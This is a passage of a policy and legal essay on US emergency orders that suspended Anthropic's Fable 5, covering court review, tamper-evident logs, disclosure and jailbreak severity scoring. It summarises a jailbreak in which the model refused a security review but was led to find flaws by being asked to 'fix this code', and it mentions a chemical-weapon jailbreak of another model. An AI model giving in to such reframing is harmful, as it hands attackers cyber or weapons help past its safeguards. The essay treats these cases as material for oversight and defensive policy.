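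These rulings weaken the best arguments against the June order. The claim that using a model is not an export rests largely on Commerce's own regulations and past advice, which a judge following *Changji Esquel* might not consider. Anthropic's evidence that rival models found the same vulnerabilities is factual, so the judge might not consider that either. The claim that Commerce skipped the 2018 Act's interagency review and public notice is more promising, because the statute itself sets out that procedure. But the Act also lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" that the law doesn't prohibit, and Changji Esquel lost because of that clause.

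Anthropic could also have argued that the government was unconstitutionally punishing it for its views. Two courts later disagreed with each other about that argument in the Pentagon dispute. Rozenshtein mentions two facts that would have helped Anthropic's case: the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Commerce could have replied that Amazon's researchers gave it a reason for the order that was specific to Fable 5.

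Judges may be becoming less deferential. Donohue (2026) finds courts less willing than before to defer on matters touching national security, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. A central part of that case was the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding something of great economic or political importance (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Switching off a model for hundreds of millions of people might be such a decision. Still, a trial judge in Washington would probably start from *Changji Esquel*, because it interpreted the same statute that Lutnick used.

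If Commerce had to announce a control and invite comments first, foreign buyers could stock up before it took effect. That is a good reason to exempt controls from advance notice, but not to prevent a judge from examining them a week later. Moloney (2025) wants to protect Commerce's power to make these listings, but also criticises the listings for poor transparency, long delays and limited court review.

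### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 11 days after the order. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers, Canadians working in Canada, could no longer do their jobs. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

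Legion relied on its position as a customer for standing to challenge an order addressed to someone else. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint cited a contractual right to use Fable 5, which Legion said was integral to its platform. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off Legion's American staff, but that argument would not have worked for the Canadian developers, whom the letter covered directly. Unlike the users in *Murthy v. Missouri*, Legion could link its loss to official action, because it could point to a written order and a shutdown the same evening. Its standing looks fairly strong, though no court ruled on it.

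On the merits, Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also invoked the major questions doctrine and the ban on using sanctions law against informational materials. The ban mattered only if the government turned to sanctions law instead, because Lutnick had cited the export control statute, which doesn't contain it. The complaint also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government would certainly have answered with section 4821.

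Commerce lifted part of the order three days after Legion sued and the rest four days later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's commentary on the June events, including its criticism of the letter that lifted the controls, isn't neutral. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge decided that question.

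American federal courts decide only live disputes, but they make an exception for government action that ends too soon to be litigated and is likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Legion could have argued that the exception applied, since Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls. But Legion was a small company that already had Fable 5 back, and winning that argument would have cost it months of legal fees.

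### What keeps developers and users out of court

Anthropic negotiated over the June order instead of suing, although it was already suing the Pentagon. When reporters asked about Legion's case, Anthropic repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought that Anthropic would plausibly win if a judge considered its arguments, but that getting that far would be difficult and that suing would mostly end the chance of a settlement. The timing also favoured negotiation, because even a certain victory after five months is worth less to a developer than a settlement after 18 days.

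A developer that expects to need officials' cooperation on its next model also has a good reason not to accuse them of breaking the law. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the government's voluntary review of new models as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If orders are reviewed only when a developer sues, some bad orders will therefore escape review, perhaps including the worst ones.

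Secret evidence makes a lawsuit harder for a developer to win. The government can ask to show classified material to the judge alone, and the developer then has to guess what it is answering. The secrecy is particularly damaging when the government's claim is technical. Without hearing from Anthropic, a judge might well have accepted the Pentagon's mistaken claim that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

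Users usually have no chance to be heard. In the special surveillance court, the target of an order neither learns about it nor appears at the hearing, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. In June the affected users knew what had happened but had no procedure for requesting an exemption. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Thezvi cites reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and that a US official called the idea "completely illogical". Since even an allied government couldn't get an exemption, a hospital or a small software company had very little hope of getting one.

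### Reasons for speed, secrecy and deference

The government has real reasons to resist review. If attackers are using a model to break into water systems, they can continue while officials try to persuade a judge. A public hearing could teach others the technique, or reveal that an agency is reading a foreign government's messages. Officials may also have information that strengthens a case that looks weak, such as which group is about to use the technique. Unlike judges, they answer to voters if they fail to prevent an attack. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of the June order, accepts that the White House needs to be able to take a model offline for good reason and should get some deference when it asserts an emergency.

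Officials tend to overstate what the need for speed and secrecy justifies. An urgent order may have to take effect before it is reviewed, but the review can still happen that week. Secrecy can justify closing the hearing, provided somebody there can argue against the government.

It makes sense for judges to defer to officials about what a foreign intelligence service intends to do, because officials know far more about that than a judge can learn in a few days. It makes much less sense for them to defer on a claim that anyone with access to the models can test. Most of the dispute in June was about whether a technique works on Fable 5 and whether it works equally well on GPT-5.5, and both can be tested this way.

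### An order that lapses unless a judge confirms it

Suppose an official suspends Larkspur AI's model Heron at 5 pm on a Friday because a government laboratory got it to write attack code. Under the design below, the order takes effect immediately and lapses after 120 hours unless a judge confirms it. The limit is in hours so that an official gains nothing by waiting for a weekend.

| Deadline | Step |
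|---|---|
| Friday, 5 pm | The order takes effect, and the court automatically receives a copy |
| Saturday, 5 pm | The government files its evidence, or the order lapses |
| Sunday, 5 pm | Two technical advisers with security clearance receive the evidence and access to Heron |
| Monday, 5 pm | Larkspur responds in writing, and a lawyer appointed for users describes the harm to them |
| Tuesday, noon | The advisers report their test results to the judge and both sides |
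| Wednesday, 9 am | The judge holds a hearing, closed where necessary |
| Wednesday, 5 pm | The judge confirms, narrows or ends the order; if there is no decision, it lapses |

A confirmed order would last up to 30 days, and each renewal would need new test results. Nobody would have to sue to get a review, so it would take place even if Larkspur were afraid to object. If an order demanded conversations or model weights, the judge would have to decide before the developer handed anything over.

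The advisers have a partial precedent in the surveillance court, which must already have at least five people its judges can ask for outside legal or technical help. For emergency orders, the court would keep a standing list of specialists who had not recently worked for the government office involved, the developer or a direct competitor.

Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposes something similar. A new agency would spend 72 hours checking an urgent claim and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency made a written finding within 30 days. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from pre-release testing. That is also the best reason to think the judge's advisers could finish by Tuesday. But Rasser's version leaves the model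 running during the 72 hours, which is bad if the danger is real, and 30 days is longer than the whole June order lasted.

The government should bear the burden of proof because it chose to act and usually holds the evidence. It would have to prove to the judge that the technique works on Heron, that it gives users dangerous help they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that no narrower measure would be enough. An official who thinks it's irrelevant whether other models give the same help will object to the second requirement. The legislature should settle this in the statute, since otherwise each judge will settle it differently.

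The standard of proof is harder to choose. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, which is right only if wrongly suspending Heron and wrongly leaving it running would do equal harm. If leaving it running would do 99 times as much harm, the reasoning behind the formula for suspending during checks gives a threshold of 1%. But if the threshold fell as the claimed harm rose, an official could win almost any case by describing a large enough disaster. The judge should therefore require the government to show that the three facts are more likely than not, and consider the size of the danger only when choosing how severe the measure should be. This rule will sometimes end an order against a real danger because the evidence made it seem only 30% likely. The official needs no judge's approval for the first five days, which partly addresses this problem.

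Larkspur, the developer, would receive the order, its legal basis, the prompts, the test results and the conditions for lifting the order. The government could withhold the name of an informant or the way it intercepted a message, but it would then have to give Larkspur a summary detailed enough for the company to respond. If it won't provide one, the judge should ignore the withheld evidence. The government would also have to show the full material to an independent lawyer with security clearance, who would argue on Larkspur's side. That lawyer couldn't discuss the secret material with Larkspur's engineers, who are often the only people able to spot a technical mistake, so the government should never be allowed to withhold a claim about how the model works.

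Under this design, the order against Fable 5 would have lapsed on June 17 unless a judge had approved it. The advisers' task would have been manageable. Moussouris, quoted by thezvi, said Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and some new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

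Repeating this would show only that the technique worked on known flaws. Thezvi suggests a better experiment, using real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos found and exploited but weaker models could not. Some testers, without knowing where the flaw was, would try to exploit it with Fable 5 and the technique, and others would try with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 did clearly better, the government's fear was justified. If it didn't, the judge would have had a good reason to end the order or limit it to the one technique. The experiment needs unpatched flaws, which is one reason the advisers must have clearance. A result from a few programs might not apply to others.

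### How the design could fail

An official could use the five days to punish a developer. Suspending Heron on the morning of its launch would do much of the damage by Wednesday, and the official could then let the order lapse without filing any evidence. The judge should therefore rule on the order even after it has ended. American courts might be unable to do so because the dispute would no longer be live, so the statute should also let Larkspur and its customers claim compensation for an order that the government can't justify. The risk of having to pay would also make honest officials more hesitant, which could be harmful in a real emergency.

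An official whose order is rejected could issue a new one the next day. Britain's rule against renewing a refused warrant is a good start, but officials could easily get around it by changing a few words. The law would have to bar any order based on substantially the same evidence as the rejected one, including an order issued by a different department or under export control law.

Judges might also confirm almost every order, because they could be blamed for an attack if they end a justified one, while confirming an unjustified one would mostly annoy a company. The advisers' report makes it harder to approve an order without thinking, but only if the advisers are willing to contradict the government. Advisers who need a security clearance for their careers may be reluctant to do that.

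Good advisers will be scarce because most people who understand the newest models work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30, so the government can't easily lend people. Government advisers would also be less independent. The court might have nobody left to appoint if two emergencies came in the same week.

Finally, a good order could lapse because the advisers ran out of time. A technique that works once in 200 attempts, or only on a secret military system, may not show up in a weekend of testing. The judge could have the power to extend the order once, for 72 hours, if the advisers explain what they still need to test. Britain's change from three working days to nine is a reason not to allow more than that.

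## Logging, disclosing and lifting orders

The government and Anthropic still disagree about what was said on the phone on June 12, and neither has published a record that would settle it. A good log would give the reviewing judge a reliable account of an order, the developer evidence when it asked for the order to be lifted, and the public a record to check once any secrecy expired.

### What to record, and who keeps it

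The log should start with the original message the duty officer saved, because a retyped copy lacks the details investigators need to trace a forgery. It should also record the result of each check, who approved or refused the order, what engineers switched off and when, the evidence the government supplied, and every later change. It should include phone calls, even if the caller cited no legal power.

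For a data handover, the log should identify the accounts and period covered but leave out the conversations, because including them would create a second copy that someone could steal.

Three bodies should keep matching records:

| Event | Issuing authority keeps | Developer keeps | Third body keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order given | Signed text, legal power, evidence, approvals | Message as received, with time and route | Serial number, time, hash of the text |
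| Order checked | Who confirmed it by phone | Result of each check; who approved or refused | Hash of each side's entry |
| Order carried out | The developer's acknowledgement | What it switched off or released, minute by minute | Hash of each side's entry |
| Order changed or lifted | New text and the test results behind it | Time each service changed or returned | Serial number, time, hash of the new text |

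An official may want to improve the recorded reasons for an order after giving it, and a developer may want to hide an hour's delay. Comparing the two sides' logs can reveal such changes, as well as orders that appear in only one log. An order that appears only in the developer's log may be a forgery, and one that appears only in the issuer's may have gone to the wrong address.

The third body could be the registry of the court that reviews orders. It would need to store only hashes (short numbers that software computes from a text), so someone who broke in would not learn who was under investigation.

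Developers may not want to keep such a log. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warn that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, since plaintiffs could use the record to prove negligence. The law should therefore require the log and set a minimum period for keeping it. Most lawsuits against the US government must be filed within six years, so seven years would be sensible.

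### How a tamper-evident log works

A *tamper-evident log* is built so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion. The usual method is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The third body would build it like this:

1. It computes a hash of each entry. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 32 bytes long whether the entry is one line or a hundred pages.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves the number of values. It repeats this until one value is left.
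3. It signs and publishes that top value, for example every day at noon.

For four entries A, B, C and D, where H means "take the hash of" and ‖ means "joined to", the top value is:

H( H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ) ‖ H( H(C) ‖ H(D) ) )

Any change to C therefore changes every value above it, including the top one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same hash.

To prove that C is in the log, the third body supplies two values, H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, joins the result to H(D) and hashes the pair, then joins that hash to the second value and hashes again. The final result should match the published top value.

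A log of 1,024 entries needs ten rounds of pairing, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The proof contains one neighbouring hash from each round, and at 32 bytes per hash it takes up 320 bytes. For a log of about a million entries, the proof would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Websites already depend on logs of this kind. Browsers use certificates to verify that a site is genuine, and public logs record the certificates so that a site's owner can spot a false one. Under the RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the technical standard for these logs, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp can later demand proof that the log included the entry. If the log can't supply it, that is evidence that the log has not operated correctly. The log's tree structure also makes it possible to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

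### Keeping the text secret

An outsider who obtains the hash of a secret order could guess the order's text and check each guess by hashing it and comparing the results, even though the hash doesn't contain the text. Suppose the outsider knows that the order follows a standard form in which only the model and date vary, with 20 possible models and 365 possible dates. That leaves only 7,300 possible texts, which a laptop could hash in less than a second.

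The remedy is to add a random 32-byte number to each entry before hashing it. The outsider would then also have to guess that number, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so in practice they can't learn anything about the order's text from the published hash. When the secrecy ends, the issuer releases the text and the random number, and anyone can check that together they produce the published hash.

The number of entries could still reveal how many orders there were. The third body can hide this by publishing at fixed times and adding dummy entries on days with few or no orders.

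*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system for sealed surveillance orders in American courts. Judges, police and companies would publish this kind of hash, called a cryptographic commitment, for each step they took. They could also prove that their records were consistent, and calculate joint totals, without showing anyone the individual orders. New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* explains that the commitment includes a promise to make the request public later. If a court then decides against releasing it, the public can at least see that something is being withheld.

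This was still a proof of concept in 2018. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* quotes Stephen William Smith, a federal magistrate judge who hoped that court administrators would adopt it.

### What the log cannot show

The most serious gap is orders that nobody logged. A hash tree protects existing entries, but it can't detect an order that an official gave by phone and both sides chose to keep secret.

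A legislature could reduce this problem by making an order binding only once it carries the third body's signed receipt, which would give developers a good reason to reject unlogged orders. Software could issue the receipt in seconds, and if the log were offline, the order could bind for an hour without one. This wouldn't help if a developer were willing to cooperate in secret, which probably only a whistleblower or an inspection would reveal.

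The tree also preserves entries that were false from the start, such as a reason an official invented. If every copy of the order is lost, nobody can recover it from the hash. A dishonest log keeper could show the developer one top value and the court another, so the keeper should publish the value in several places it doesn't control.

### Gag orders and reporting in bands

American national security letters show how an order can stay secret after the reason for secrecy has passed. The FBI uses these letters to demand subscriber and billing records from communications companies without going to a judge. It can forbid the company to mention the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations.

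Since 2015, a company that objects to a disclosure ban has been able to make the government ask a court, within 30 days, to uphold it. The FBI must also reconsider the ban three years after opening a full investigation, and again when the investigation closes. No further review is scheduled if the ban survives both, though the company can still go to court. For emergency orders, it would be better to end secrecy on a fixed date unless a judge extends it, because a company that has forgotten an old letter is unlikely to sue over it.

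Companies may report the number of national security demands they receive only in bands, which range from 0–999 down to 0–99. The narrower bands combine more kinds of demand, and figures in the narrowest can be published only after a year's delay. The government argues that exact figures would help foreign spies work out which services it is watching. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023.

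The argument has some force for surveillance, especially at a small company where the number might change from zero to one the week after a suspect joins, but almost none for suspension orders. If a government normally gives two or three a year, the report would still say "0–99" in a year when officials gave thirty times as many.

### The British notice to Apple

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users abroad. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. Under the Act, recipients need the government's permission to reveal that such a notice exists. Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. Apple couldn't confirm the notice, but people could fairly easily infer from this change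 that it had received one.

Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but in April the tribunal ruled that the public could know the "bare details", such as the parties' names.

The end of the notice was also unclear. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users. The public therefore learned of both notices from the press and of the concession from a foreign official.

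The first notice was hard to keep secret, because a company of Apple's size can't remove a well-known feature without people noticing. Almost any order to suspend a popular model would also be hard to keep secret. An order that secretly changed a model's answers would be much harder to detect, which is another reason to ban such orders.

### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The European Union publishes far more about what online platforms remove. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons, without personal data, for each decision to remove or restrict content. The Commission publishes the statements in a database that holds billions of them.

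Government orders don't have to appear in the database, because the duty to give a statement of reasons doesn't apply to an order from an authority under Article 9. The database also doesn't contain the removed content, so a researcher can count decisions labelled "illegal speech" but can't judge whether the label was right. The duty to give reasons falls on online platforms, so it probably doesn't cover a service designated as a search engine, as part of ChatGPT now is.

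A register of emergency orders could be much smaller and more useful. With only a few dozen entries a year, it could include the full text of each order, the reasons for it, and a link to the later decision to confirm or lift it.

### Publish now, later, or only as totals

Publishing an order immediately lets customers, rival developers and outside specialists challenge a weak order while they can still change the result. It can also point attackers to a vulnerability or damage a company over a mistaken accusation. For a suspension, most of that harm happens even without publication, because users notice within minutes and start guessing why.

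Delaying disclosure protects an investigation or gives engineers time for a repair. But if an order against a new product is disclosed a year later, the product's launch may have failed and the official who issued the order may have left office. Publishing only totals is the safest option but the least informative, since readers can't tell an outrageous order from any other in a count.

The best choice depends on the kind of order:

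- The government should publish suspension orders within a day, leaving out instructions that would help an attacker.
- It should publish output restrictions just as quickly, without the test prompts.
- It should keep individual data handovers secret for a fixed period, such as 90 days, which a judge can extend. Exact totals should come out every six months.

The third body should publish an order's hash immediately in every case, so that a delay doesn't give anyone time to rewrite it.

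### Who lifts an order, and on what test

Every order should name an official, and a deputy, who can lift it before it lapses or a judge ends it.

Officials should lift an order when the reason for giving it no longer applies. If an official suspends a model over one jailbreak technique, they should lift the suspension when that technique stops working, even if others still work. Requiring that no jailbreaks remain would set an impossible condition. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples, and no amount of training makes that boundary perfect. It notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a technique that worked on Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer tasks within days.

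If the conditions for lifting an order are vague, other developers can't work out what they would need to do. In the letter that partly lifted the June controls, Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Axios saw the letter and still found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the concerns.

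Even a figure as high as the 99% for Anthropic's new classifier leaves room for repeated attempts to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The test should therefore count useful answers rather than unblocked ones, and allow for how many attempts someone could make before the developer closed the account.

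The test also needs a deadline. Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented developer, reports on a Monday morning that it has repaired Heron. The government laboratory could have 72 hours to run the agreed test, and the official could then have 24 hours to lift the order or send Larkspur the transcripts of the failures. If the official did neither, the order would end on Friday morning. A dangerous model might then return because the laboratory was too busy to test it in time, but the official could issue a new order as soon as the model failed a test.

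### Telling customers

Spencer Fane points out that commercial customers received no official notice when the June controls began or ended, and had no say in either decision. It also notes that many contracts had no suitable remedy for the 18-day suspension the government ordered. They usually give customers a credit for short outages and may let them cancel after very long ones. The firm advises customers to ask developers for a contractual promise to tell them promptly about any such order.

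The government should publish the date an order ends, and the developer should tell customers what has changed. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, which passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its software on the original version might need to test it again. The developer should restore access without waiting for customers to retest, but let them choose when to switch back.

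Customers also need to know whether the government has attached conditions that could take the model away again.

### Promises made for release

A developer whose best model has been taken offline will promise a great deal to get it back online. If the promises stay secret, outsiders can't judge whether the government asked for too much, and other developers can't tell what it will expect of them. Officials should publish every promise, leaving out only details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

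A company may concede more and settle sooner if its promises stay secret. But the government could later cite a breach of those promises as a reason to suspend the model again. A simple rule would bar officials from relying on a promise they haven't published. Promises should also concern the danger that led to the order and end on a stated date, so that a fault in one model doesn't become a permanent licence condition for the whole company.

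### A severity score as the test

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it was developing with other companies to grade jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the proposal is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws.

The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer adds up points for the technique's gain over existing tools, its breadth, its ease of use and its ease of discovery. If the technique offers no gain over existing tools, the level is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the scorer may raise if, for instance, no quick repair exists.

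In June, the technique in Amazon's report would probably have rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's view and close to CJS-4 on the officials' view. The scale alone wouldn't have settled the disagreement, but it would have shown that trying the same tasks on other models could.

The draft is awkward as a legal test because the score depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Similarly, an order against Heron could become unjustified because a competitor released an equally dangerous model. That makes sense if the question is what suspending Heron alone would prevent. But if several developers release such models one after another, each release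 lowers the other models' scores, and officials may never act against any of them.

The score for ease of discovery rewards secrecy, because a technique gets zero if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and the maximum if it leaks. An official could therefore raise the score by being careless with the evidence.

The rule that a scorer can raise a level but never lower it suits a developer deciding which faults to fix first. In a statute, it would let an official reclassify a minor jailbreak as critical at their discretion. An order should depend on the calculated score, and an official who wants to use a higher one should have to persuade the judge.

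With those changes, a score could be a useful minimum. For example, the law could allow an output restriction only at CJS-2 or above and a suspension only at CJS-3 or above, and require the official to lift the order when a new score falls below the threshold. The score couldn't be the only test, because the draft covers only cyberattacks, not help with biological weapons, a model that escapes control, or the theft of a model by a foreign state.

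### Who should do the scoring

Developers shouldn't score jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, because they like to advertise that their safeguards withstand attack. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

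Competitors aren't much better, since a high score could win them customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is well placed to circulate reports. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing*. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. But someone other than developers still needs to apply a scale that developers wrote.

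CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and grade it on four criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft. One criterion, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score separately, is whether the technique works only in a single exchange or also when the model carries out long tasks on its own. The response would rise with the risk, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

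These agencies have the access and probably the skill. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, and the NSA reportedly wanted controls before Fable 5 was released. Both might find it hard to publish a score that embarrassed their superiors.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would score jailbreaks against a standard rubric and tell every affected developer at the same time. In July 2026 researchers from several universities released a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, though developers don't have to respond. A clearinghouse would need public money, because one that relied on developers for funding would have trouble giving them bad scores.

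The law could require CAISI and the clearinghouse to each produce a score without seeing the other's. An official could act on CAISI's score for the first few days, and the judge would then see both. A difference of one level would be normal for a new scale. If each level is five times as serious as the last, a difference of two means that the scorers disagree about the danger by a factor of 25, and the judge should have them repeat the tests together before extending the order.
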